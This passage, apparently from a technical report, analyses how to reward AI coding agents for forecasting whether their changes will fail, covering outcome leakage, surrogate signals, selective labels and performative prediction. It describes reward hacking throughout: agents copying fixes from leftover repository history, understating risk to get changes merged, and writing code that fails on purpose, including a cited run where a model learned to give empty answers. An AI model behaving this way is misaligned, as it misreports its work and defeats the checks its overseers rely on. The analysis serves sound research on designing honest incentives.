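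The agent can rerun an old test, but the conditions from that day are harder to restore, because the company may not have kept the traffic, the bank's responses or the settings of other services. The agent also learns only forecasting from this method. The method can't reward it for writing safer retry logic, because the outcome came from code that someone had already written.

### Outcomes the model remembers

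The model may have read about the outcome during its original training. Xu and colleagues call this "parametric leakage", as opposed to "feature leakage", where the answer is hidden in the material the forecaster receives.

Even a vague memory can distort the score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score falls by a share of

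1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

If an agent's partial memory of an outcome moves its forecast halfway toward what happened, its Brier score falls by 75%. For example, if the retry change failed and the agent would have given failure a 5% chance without the memory, the memory raises that forecast to 52.5% and cuts the Brier score from 0.9025 to 0.226.

Remembering an outcome improves an agent's score most when the outcome is surprising, which here means a failure. When the agent correctly gives every change a 5% risk, failures account for 95% of its expected Brier score. If it remembers one failure in five well enough to raise those forecasts to 52.5%, its average score improves by 0.0068, about four times what it would lose by forecasting 1% instead of 5% for every change. Training would then reward the agent for recalling incidents, which doesn't help it predict the effects of a change that nobody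 has merged yet.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They gave five leading models questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, which an auditor would take for leakage. A model's training data legitimately gives it more information about the period close to its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor can't distinguish this advantage from memorised outcomes using scores alone.

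They propose two better checks. An auditor can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose training data contain none of the outcomes. Both checks detected leaks that the researchers had planted. Telling a model to ignore later events is not a substitute, because models can't reliably judge how recent each piece of their knowledge is, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

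The safest choice is to use only changes merged after the model's training data ended. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that published cutoff dates are approximate, and treats the model's release date as the firm limit. Following that rule brings back much of the wait. If a model comes out on 1 June, a team has no usable 90-day outcomes until 30 August. The problem is smaller for private code, since outside model developers are unlikely to have trained on a company's internal incident reviews.

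### Answers left in the workspace

An agent can also look up the outcome. If the training system restores the old code but leaves later commits in the repository, one command will show whether someone reverted the change.

Benchmark builders have made the mistake of leaving later history where agents can read it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public test environments for SWE-bench Pro can retain later commits, branches and tags. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history for an issue number, found a commit containing the fix it needed and followed it almost line for line. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), removing later commits from 300 tasks lowered the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 percentage points and that of Kimi 2.6 by 5.0, and none of the eight models tested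 did better afterwards. Copying the answer is even easier when the task is to forecast a revert, because the agent only has to find out whether one exists.

The better solution to this is to delete only the history after the change. Deleting the whole history would also work, but it would remove earlier reverts and other evidence that a forecaster could fairly use.

An agent can also find the answer through web search, even when results are filtered by date. *ForecastGym* (2026) found leaks with every search provider it tested. One provider, Exa, left 61% of its results undated, and its filter let all of those through. With Exa's filtered results, a Gemini model had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the prediction market's score on live evidence. Stricter filtering helps a lot. In *OracleProto* (2026), only 1.37% of the results that passed the filter still leaked. If leaks are independent,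 though, an agent that reads 20 such results has a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) recommends frozen copies of the web instead. For most code changes, a team could turn web search off.

The choice of examples can give answers away too. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions written from news reports favour events that happened. Similarly, a training set built from incident reviews would contain far too many failures. Paleka and colleagues also warn that one training question can reveal the answer to another. If a bank outage on 30 April led engineers to revert ten changes, the model could learn from the first few that changes merged that spring tend to fail, and use this to "forecast" the rest.

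### Old changes by people, new changes by agents

Most of a company's history consists of code that people wrote, and agents may fail differently, as their different revert and bug-fix rates suggest.

If agent changes differ from human ones only in their overall failure rate, the team can correct the forecasts once it knows the outcomes of the first cohort of agent changes. If the warning signs differ, the forecasts are harder to correct. One predictor in Meta's simple risk model was the author's experience, which means little for a newly released agent. A forecaster trained on people's changes may also have learned to associate untidy code with failure, while an agent can write tidy code that overloads a bank. The team should therefore reserve some recent agent changes for testing, even if it trains mostly on older human ones.

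### When can an early signal replace the outcome?

A surrogate is an early signal used in place of a late outcome. The retry change produces several:

- **Test results** arrive before merging, but nearly every merged change has passed its tests, so they hardly distinguish one merged change from another.
- **A risk model's score**, such as Meta's Diff Risk Score, is also available before merging. It contains no news about what happened afterwards, so an agent rewarded for matching it would learn to copy the risk model, mistakes included.
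- **A canary release** provides the first evidence from real payments, a day after merging.
- **Error rates** in the first hours after the full rollout show how the change behaves under that day's load.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state the condition for replacing the outcome, which they take from a 1989 paper by Prentice. Once we know the surrogate, S, and the facts from before the change, knowing which change was made must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Leaving the earlier facts out of the notation,

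P(y = 1 | S, change) = P(y = 1 | S).

A slow memory leak violates this condition. Suppose a change makes the payment service claim 20 megabytes of memory an hour without releasing it, and the server has 8 gigabytes free. The service will run out of memory after about 17 days, but on the first day its error rate is the same as with a harmless change. Two changes can therefore have identical canary results even though one is almost certain to fail, so the canary result can't substitute for the outcome.

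In this case the team can repair the surrogate by adding memory growth to the signals it records. An early signal for the retry change is harder to find, because only 5% of payments use the new limit on 4 March. Even if the bank fails half of all requests that day, the canary raises the bank's load only from 1.5 to 1.52 requests per payment, compared with 1.875 after the full rollout. Any overload would also hit both versions, so comparing them would not reveal it. A load test with a simulated bank would give a better early signal than a longer canary.

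### The surrogate index

No single early signal is likely to satisfy the condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is the expected outcome given all of those signals. The researcher estimates the index from older cases with known outcomes, then applies it to new cases.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of a company's past changes showed slightly more errors in the canary, though not enough to stop the rollout. Of these, 24% later failed, compared with 4% of the changes with clean canaries, for an overall failure rate of 5%. If a new version of the agent produces slightly raised errors in 10% of its canaries, the index predicts a failure rate of

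0.10 × 24% + 0.90 × 4% = 6%.

The team has this estimate within days, but it is correct only if the surrogate condition holds and canary results predict later outcomes in the same way for the new agent's changes as for the old changes. Athey and colleagues call the second requirement comparability. It can also fail when a forecaster trained on human changes judges an agent's.

The index was tested on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from other Californian sites, using only the first six quarters of data, gave an estimate of 6.1 points with a 35% smaller standard error. Averaging the effect over those six quarters would have given 11.7. But with only one quarter of data the index gave 1.1, and only the nine-year results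 could confirm that six quarters were enough. A test of whether the sites were comparable also failed at six quarters, so the close match may be partly luck.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index more broadly, on nine long trials of development programmes. It consistently understated positive effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and its standard errors were about half the size of those from the real long-term outcomes. Bernard and colleagues suggest missing surrogates as one reason for the understatement. Similarly, a harmful code change could look milder than it is if a surrogate such as memory growth isn't measured.

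A surrogate can mislead even when a change affects the outcome only through it, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). For example, careful teams may have clean canaries and also fix small faults before they become incidents. Past data would then overstate how much a clean canary by itself lowers the risk of an incident.

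### What short tests miss

The nearest large-scale evidence from software comes from online platforms, which often test a change on some users for a week or two and want to know its effect months later. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 tests at Netflix. They led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always predicting no significant effect would have matched the 63-day conclusion about 79% of the time. Someone using the 14-day predictions to approve changes would have approved 65% of those that the 63-day results supported, and 79% of their approvals would have been correct. None of the approved changes would have been significantly harmful in the 63-day results.

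*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, though its size often changes. In one exception, Facebook gave content quality less weight in its ranking for some users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

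These results may not carry over to production incidents. Netflix averaged a daily measurement over many users, so the first 14 days were part of the 63-day result. Sigerson and colleagues report that early versions of the final measure can work poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event such as a travel booking. Incidents are also rare, one-off events, so a first-week count will be zero for almost every change, including most that later fail.

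### Learning from signals along the way

An early signal can speed up learning without fully replacing the final outcome. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* splits the forecast between two models. One predicts the early signal from the item, and the other predicts the final outcome from the early signal. The first model can learn within days. The second has to wait for final outcomes, but what it learns from them applies to every item, including new ones.

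Suppose the agent expects 5% of retry changes to cause slightly raised errors in the canary. After a few weeks of canaries, the share turns out to be 30%. Using the failure rates from the example above, the agent can immediately raise its forecast for the next retry change from 5% to

0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 4% = 10%.

An agent that learned only from final outcomes would keep forecasting 5% until the first windows closed. In theory, learning from earlier signals as well helps most when many forecasts about a new kind of item arrive before any outcome. Regret then grows roughly with the sum of the delay and the number of kinds of item, rather than with their product.

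One experiment used GitHub data to forecast whether a project would receive at least three commits in the next three weeks, with the first week's commits as the early signal. When the researchers switched from quiet projects to busy ones, the two-part forecasters recovered about 2.5 weeks sooner than the direct forecaster, which used only final outcomes. In a second experiment, on purchases in an online marketplace, the plain two-part model did worse than the direct forecaster when the mix of items changed slowly, because the early signal lacked some of the information needed to predict the final outcome. Adding a correction learned from the final outcomes removed most of that disadvantage.

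### A provisional reward, corrected later

A team could apply the same idea to the agent's reward. Let m be the chance of failure that the surrogate index gives after the first week. The provisional Brier score is the score the team expects at that point:

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

When the window closes, the team adds the correction

(y − m)(1 − 2p),

and the total is exactly the ordinary Brier score. If the agent forecast 5% for the retry change and a clean canary puts m at 4%, the provisional score is 0.0385. A failure adds 0.864, for a total of 0.9025, while 90 days without a failure subtract 0.036, leaving 0.0025.

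The agent learns the right probabilities from the provisional scores alone if the index is accurate, because the corrections then average zero. If the index is wrong, the agent learns to repeat its error. Suppose the index assumes that 4% of changes fail after a clean canary, but the rate for the new agent's changes is 6%. If 5% of canaries show raised errors, the agent learns to report an average failure probability of 5% when the true rate is 6.9%, and running more canaries won't reveal the mistake.

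The table uses the earlier example of the team that merges ten changes a day and has 300 closed windows after 120 days. It assumes that the index is known exactly and that all 1,200 changes have canary results. The standard errors are for the case where the index is right.

| Estimate of the failure rate | Standard error | Error if 6% fail after a clean canary |
|---|---|---|
| Index only, 1,200 changes | 0.13 points | 1.9 points too low |
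| Outcomes only, 300 changes | 1.26 points | None |
| Index plus correction from the 300 outcomes | 1.24 points | None |

The correction removes the bias but brings back nearly all the noise, because this canary explains only 4% of the variation in outcomes. Even a surrogate that explained half of it would reduce the standard error only to 1.0 points. Most of the gain in speed therefore depends on trusting the index. Similarly, Athey and colleagues found that with six quarters of signals in the job-training data, assuming the surrogate condition cut the standard error to a third.

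*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) develops the general form of this correction for studies in which only some cases have final outcomes. Among the cases that have one, those that were more likely to lack it get more weight. For code, the correction always comes from changes at least 90 days old, so it can't reveal a new kind of mistake that the agent began making last week.

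Xu and colleagues describe a similar choice in training news forecasters, where a market price from after the forecast can serve as a reward before the outcome is known. Prices provide feedback much more often than final outcomes do, but they also reflect traders' errors.

The model will have changed by the time the correction arrives, so applying it to the old rollout causes the off-policy problems described earlier. A team could instead use each completed cohort twice. It would update the index with the new outcomes, then restore the old changes, hide everything that happened after merging and score new forecasts from the current model. The agent would learn quickly from the provisional rewards about faults that show up in a canary, and would learn about memory leaks and month-end overloads from the restored changes, at least three months after the merge.

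## What if the forecast decides whether the change is merged?

In the examples so far, the team merged the retry change regardless of the agent's forecast. A team that trusts its agent will want to act on the forecasts, such as by merging every change with a forecast below 10% and holding back the rest. The forecast then determines which outcomes the team sees, and a proper scoring rule may no longer reward honest forecasts.

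### Changes that never get a verdict

If the team holds back the retry change because the agent called it risky, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample.

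The agent in the earlier example gave 100 of 1,000 changes a 23% risk and the other 900 a 3% risk. If the team holds back the 100, it will see 27 failures among the 900, which fits the 3% forecasts. It would see the same result whether the true risk of the held-back changes was 3% or 60%. An agent that overestimates the risk of changes to retry logic would therefore never get the results that could correct it. Lenders have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate a credit model is for all applicants.

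Retraining on the accepted cases can make a model's predictions worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an extreme example that could describe a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, and raising its confidence in one tenth of the applicants lowers its confidence in the rest. The lender accepts only that tenth, and they all repay, so retraining pushes the parameter to its limit. The model ends up badly wrong about the applicants it rejects. A more flexible model would not have to link the two groups, but it would still have no data on the rejected one.

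The weighting method for unfinished windows doesn't help here because it divides by the chance of seeing an outcome, which is zero for a change the team would never merge. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even if no relevant facts are hidden. Hidden facts make the problem harder, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out for judges who know things that the record omits. Similarly, a reviewer might hold back the retry change after hearing that the bank plans maintenance.

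Differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may accept a case that another would reject. If a company assigns reviewers more or less at random, it can use the outcomes of changes that lenient reviewers merge to estimate roughly what would happen if the changes that strict reviewers hold back were merged. It can't do this for changes that every reviewer would refuse.

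Valdrighi and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the team states a range for the risk of each held-back change, say 5% to 40%, and trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of its error within that range. The researchers prove that each round of retraining then gives a result within a limited distance of the one complete data would give, and that a narrower range makes that limit smaller. The method requires the team to know a range that contains the true risk.

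### How a proper rule stops rewarding honesty

Missing outcomes also change what the agent gains by reporting. Suppose a change has a true failure risk of 20%, and the team merges only when the forecast is below 10%. A merged change scores 1 − (p − y)² and a held-back change scores 0. An honest agent reports 20%, the team holds the change back, and the agent gets nothing. If the agent reports 9% instead, the team merges the change and the expected score is

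1 − (0.09 − 0.20)² − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.83.

Even a change that is certain to fail would earn 0.17 this way. The agent therefore learns to report less than 10% for everything.

Removing the 1 reverses the problem. Under −(p − y)², a merged change can score at most 0, which is what a held-back change always scores. For a change with a 1% risk, the expected score is −0.0099 if the agent reports honestly and 0 if it reports 10% or more, so the agent learns to call every change risky.

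In ordinary scoring, the constant 1 is harmless because the agent gets it whatever forecast it reports. Here the constant is a bonus for getting the team to merge the change, so its size determines how the agent behaves.

| Constant added to −(p − y)² | 1% risk, reported honestly | 20% risk, reported as 9% | Any change held back | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.990 | +0.828 | 0 | Report less than 10% for everything |
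| 0 | −0.010 | −0.172 | 0 | Report at least 10% for everything |
| 0.09 | +0.080 | −0.082 | 0 | Report less than 10% only when the risk is below 10% |

The last row works because 0.09 is the expected Brier score of an honest forecast at the 10% cutoff (0.10 × 0.90). If the true risk q is above 10%, the highest-scoring forecast that still gets the change merged is just under 10%, with an expected score of about 0.08 − 0.8q. This is negative, so the agent does better if the team holds the change back. If q is below 10%, a merge has a positive expected score, which is highest when the agent reports honestly.

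The team could get the same merge decisions without asking for a probability by giving the agent 1 point for each sound change it recommends and taking away 9 for each that fails. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the business equivalent, in which a company choosing between solar and wind power offers its adviser a share of the profit. The team would need to know how the harm from a failure compares with the benefit of a sound change, because a 10% cutoff is right only if the harm is nine times the benefit.

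The agent's other rewards can upset this balance. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if the forecast says rain, and a forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The remedy is a compensation rule, which sets the forecaster's payment so that the payment plus the private benefit is a proper score. If the retry agent also gets 0.5 points from its task reward whenever the team merges, it will try to get a change merged whenever the risk is below 72.5%. Subtracting 0.5 from the forecasting score of merged changes restores the 10% cutoff. But underestimating the benefit by only 0.04 raises the effective cutoff to 15%.

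Scoring the agent by its improvement on the base rate doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A, so the expert profits by pretending that B is incompetent. Similarly, against a base rate of 5%, the agent gains an average of 0.0104 by reporting 9% for the change with a 20% risk, and gains nothing if the team holds the change back.

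### Why a strict cutoff cannot reward full honesty

With the constant set to 0.09, the team merges the right changes, but the agent has no reason to distinguish an 11% risk from a 60% risk. No other formula can fix this, because a held-back change has no outcome and its score can depend only on the agent's forecast. If a forecast of 11% scored better than one of 60%, an agent that believed 60% would report 11%, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about an action that the decision-maker never takes.

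Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this distorts a choice among several actions, using an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). In a software version, a team has two possible repairs for a fault, one with a 50% chance of working and one with 25%, and always picks the one with the better forecast. Under the log score, an honest expert expects −0.69. If the expert says that the better repair has only a 20% chance, the team picks the other one, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.56. The expert scores better with the worse repair because its failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can prevent this when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

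The result matters less than it seems when the choice is between two versions of the retry change. If both versions have a risk below 50%, the safer one is also more predictable, so the Brier and log scores already favour it. The danger comes from the option of not merging, which gives the agent a fixed score regardless of risk.

### Merging some risky changes at random

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every action some chance, and to divide the score by that chance. In the payment example, the team would follow these steps:

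1. Merge every change with a forecast below 10%.
2. For any other change, draw a random number and merge it anyway with a probability of 5%.
3. Score each merged change when its window closes, and multiply the score by 20 if it was one of the random merges.
4. Give every held-back change a score of 0.

The honest report of 20% now leads to a merge one time in twenty, and the score is then multiplied by 20. Its expected value is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, compared with about 0.83 for reporting 9%. The difference is 0.0121, the same as if the team merged everything. The constant again has no effect on which report scores best, because after the multiplication it adds the same amount to every report's expected score.

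Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. They will prepare evenly only if every question might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more.

This causes failures and noise for the team. The table shows both for changes with an honestly reported risk of 20%, scored with −(p − y)².

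| Chance that the team merges a risky change | Multiplier | Failures per 1,000 such changes | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 200 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 5 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 1.28 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 2.88 |

At 5%, the team accepts ten failures it could have avoided, and the scores vary about five times as much as they would if it merged everything. At 1%, a single failure produces a penalty of 64 points, which could dominate a training update. In the decision markets of Chen and colleagues, where the scores are payments, the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The constant no longer affects the best report, but adding 1 to the score raises the standard deviation in the third row from 1.28 to 3.8, so a trainer should leave the constant out.

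An engineer would also have to merge a change into the payment service if a random draw selected it, even after the agent had warned against it. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do this may not be credible. The team doesn't have to publish its probabilities in advance, but the agent's incentive depends on risky changes having a real chance of being merged.

Engineers can get some of the same information without merging risky changes in full. A staging environment is a copy of the service without real customers, so the team can run every held-back change there and pay only for the machines. A canary puts a small number of real customers at risk. If a failure hurts only the customers on the new version, running every risky change on 5% of payments does the same average harm as merging 5% of the risky changes in full. The canary also gives an outcome for every change, so the scores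 need no multiplier.

The agent must then forecast the event that the team will observe, such as "this change will raise the canary's error rate within a week". Its skill at these forecasts may not carry over to production, since a small canary can fail to reveal that a change would overload the bank. A sensible team could test most held-back changes in staging and merge others at random only in services where a failure would do little harm.

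### When a warning prevents the failure

A forecast can also affect the outcome of a change that the team does merge. If the agent warns of a high risk, an engineer may review the code more closely, notice that the pause between retries is missing and add it. This is performative prediction, in which a forecast alters the probability of the event it describes. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a medical example, in which predicting a disease leads to early treatment that prevents it.

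Suppose the retry change has a 20% risk if nobody expects trouble, and every 10 points in the forecast bring enough extra review to lower the risk by 5 points. After a forecast p, the risk is

f(p) = 0.20 − 0.5p.

If the agent correctly reports a 20% risk, the review lowers the risk to 10%, which makes the forecast wrong. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) therefore count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, p = f(p), meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Here the fixed point is 13.3%, because a forecast of 13.3% prompts enough review to lower the risk to 13.3%.

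The Brier score doesn't lead the agent there.

| Forecast | Risk after the review | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.116 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 22.5% | 8.75% | 0.099 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.160 |

The agent scores best by reporting 22.5%, more than twice the risk that remains after the extra review. Exaggerating lowers its score by making the forecast less accurate, but the extra review raises the score by more because it makes the outcome more predictable. The review also makes the payment service safer, so a team might not mind the exaggeration until it tries to use the number to compare this change with others.

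In other cases the distortion makes the agent understate the risk. Suppose that engineers revert a change at the first sign of trouble if the agent has warned about it. A higher forecast p then makes a revert more likely, say with probability f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 10%, since f(0.1) = 0.1, but the agent gets its best score by reporting zero, when the true risk is 5%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal: under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule the team chooses. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the absolute slope of f times the distance between the forecast and 50%. The 22.5% forecast reaches this limit exactly (0.5 × 0.275 = 0.1375). Deployed code rarely fails, so honest forecasts lie far from 50%, where the limit allows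 larger errors.

If there are only two outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as they like. But precision must then matter far more at some probabilities than at others. In one version, it matters exponentially more near 67% than near 50%, and a model trained with that rule might forecast badly wherever precision matters little. With three outcomes, such as "sound", "reverted" and "caused an incident", no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

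They also simulated the Brier score in simple artificial settings, where errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. Their two-outcome simulations cover only forecasts that make the predicted outcome more likely, as in the revert example, and don't directly test warnings that prevent failures. The general limit on the error applies to both.

Changing the training procedure is more promising than changing the formula. The distortion arises when the agent gets credit for the effect of its forecast on the outcome. If the trainer instead treats the observed failure rate as given and fits the next forecast to it, then under suitable conditions the forecasts converge to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the failure rate that results from it. Starting from 20%, the forecasts in the example would go to 10%, 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, approaching 13.3%. With a 90-day window, those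 four rounds take about a year. If each extra percentage point in the forecast led the team to remove more than a point of risk, the forecasts would swing further apart each round.

A team could draw several forecasts of the same outcome for the finished change, show the engineers one at random, and train only on the others. The hidden forecasts can't influence the review or the merge decision, so the agent gains nothing by distorting them. This method is inferred from the theory and hasn't been tested. It also doesn't supply outcomes for changes that the team holds back.

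### Paying for honesty through audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an inspector who may catch a false forecast and penalize the agent. The further the forecast is from the true probability, the more likely the agent is to be caught. Chan also studies two ways a forecast can change the true probability. In one, the true probability moves towards the forecast, and in the other, an extreme forecast moves it back towards 50%.

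In both models, every strictly proper rule makes the agent misreport, except at special values such as 50%. Audits reduce the misreporting but don't eliminate it. For example, if the true risk starts at 20% and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the report that scores best under the Brier score is 5% without audits. It rises to 15% with a moderate audit penalty and to 19% with a penalty seven times as large.

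Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and giving the agent a constant reward minus the audit penalty. The agent's reward then doesn't depend on the outcome, and it does best by reporting honestly. But the audit requires someone to already know the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm.

For code, the nearest equivalent would be to penalise forecasts that differ greatly from those other models make from the same saved evidence. The agent would learn to imitate those models, including their mistakes, and would no longer learn from the outcome on 1 June. Chan also treats the probability before the forecast as the true one. In the review example that would be 20%, although the risk falls to 10% once the engineers have read the forecast.

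### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's method, the forecaster first gives a separate forecast for each possible response, for instance "20% with an ordinary review, 5% with a second reviewer". Once the team has chosen a response, the forecast can influence little except how carefully the second reviewer reads. This turns performative prediction back into the problem of choosing an action, which Othman and Sandholm showed can't be solved with one forecaster and a symmetrical score.

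Hudson offers a solution for cases with two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its own proper score minus the average of the others' proper scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because its rivals benefit equally.

Suppose two forecasters both believe a change has a 20% risk, and the team merges it if either reports less than 10%. If both report 20%, the team holds the change back and both score 0. If one reports 9% instead, the team merges the change, and that forecaster expects to lose 0.0121 to its rival. The rule also discourages excessive caution. If both report 20% when the true risk is 5%, either can expect to gain 0.0225 by reporting 5%. If merging required both to report less than 10%, neither could correct the error alone.

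Hudson proves that when all forecasters know the same facts, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. Among symmetrical rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasters still have little incentive to be honest about actions not taken. The team can strengthen that incentive by sometimes choosing at random, but it needs to include only actions whose risk it would accept if it knew the truth. It never has to risk merging a catastrophic change, which the method of Chen and colleagues would require.

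The only experiments are in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the models learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Models trained with an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about the other actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

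GRPO's group-relative advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, already has this zero-sum form. For n forecasts that share one merge decision, it equals Hudson's score times (n − 1)/n, and the troublesome constant cancels out. This protection disappears if a training system simulates a separate merge decision for each forecast and gives a 0 to any forecast whose change is held back. When the system replays old changes with known outcomes, it should score every forecast, including those above the cutoff.

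The weak point is the assumption that forecasters have the same facts. Suppose one forecaster has run the load test and knows that the risk is 32%, while its rival has skipped the test and reports 5%. The team merges the change if the average forecast is below 10%. If the better-informed forecaster honestly reports 32%, the change isn't merged and it earns nothing. If it reports 14% instead, the change is merged and it expects to win 0.0405 from its rival. The same incentive to understate the risk arises if a trainer compares rollouts that ran the load test with rollouts that didn't. The team can remove this incentive by basing the merge decision on a forecast from outside the group.

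## How can an agent score well without forecasting honestly?

The agent that forecasts whether the retry change will work also wrote the change. It can therefore raise its score by changing the code instead of the forecast. For example, it could write code that is certain to fail and then correctly predict the failure.

### Failing on purpose

Let s be the chance that a change succeeds, meaning that its 90-day window closes with y = 0. If the agent honestly reports a failure probability of 1 − s, its expected Brier reward is

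−s(1 − s).

For the retry change, with s = 0.95, this is −0.0475. If the agent instead writes code that crashes on the first payment and predicts failure with certainty, s is 0 and the reward is also 0, which is the highest score even a flawless change can get.

The obvious repair is to add 1 point whenever the change succeeds. The expected reward is then s − s(1 − s) = s², which rises with every improvement in the code. The same repair doesn't work for the log score, where the expected total is

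s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

| Chance of success | Brier only | Brier plus 1 for success | Log plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, an agent does better by failing on purpose whenever its best attempt has less than about a 65% chance of success. An agent whose changes succeed 95% of the time has no such incentive. The coding models in the overconfidence study described earlier would have had that incentive on most tasks, because they solved only 22% to 35% of them.

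The two scores differ in how much they penalize a forecaster for being surprised. When success becomes slightly more likely, the agent collects the bonus slightly more often, but it also takes the forecasting loss for a success more often and the loss for a failure less often. Under the Brier score, the loss is (1 − s)² after a success and s² after a failure. The first exceeds the second by 1 − 2s, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 always offsets the difference. Under the log score the difference is ln((1 − s)/s), which grows without limit as s approaches zero. AlphaBet's floor of 0.001 under probabilities caps the difference at 6.9, so a bonus of 7 is enough. The bonus can be too small under the Brier score as well. If success earns only half a point, an agent with less than a 50% chance of succeeding scores better by failing on purpose.

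The bonus also has to depend on the event that the agent forecasts. Suppose a team gives 1 point for passing hidden tests and subtracts the Brier score of the 90-day forecast. Retry code that passes the tests and has a 5% risk of failing in production earns 0.9525 on average if the agent forecasts 5%. Code that passes the tests but is certain to fail in production earns the full 1 if the agent predicts the failure. An engineer who saw a 100% forecast would refuse to merge the change. A team loses this protection if it hides forecasts from its engineers to keep them from affecting the outcome.

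### The combined reward in training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues tested combining a correctness point with a Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers each depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model gave an answer and then its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

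| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | – |
| Brier only, with no updates to the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The fourth row shows the deliberate failure that the formula predicts. That run started from the first-row model, which already answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the model learned during training to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

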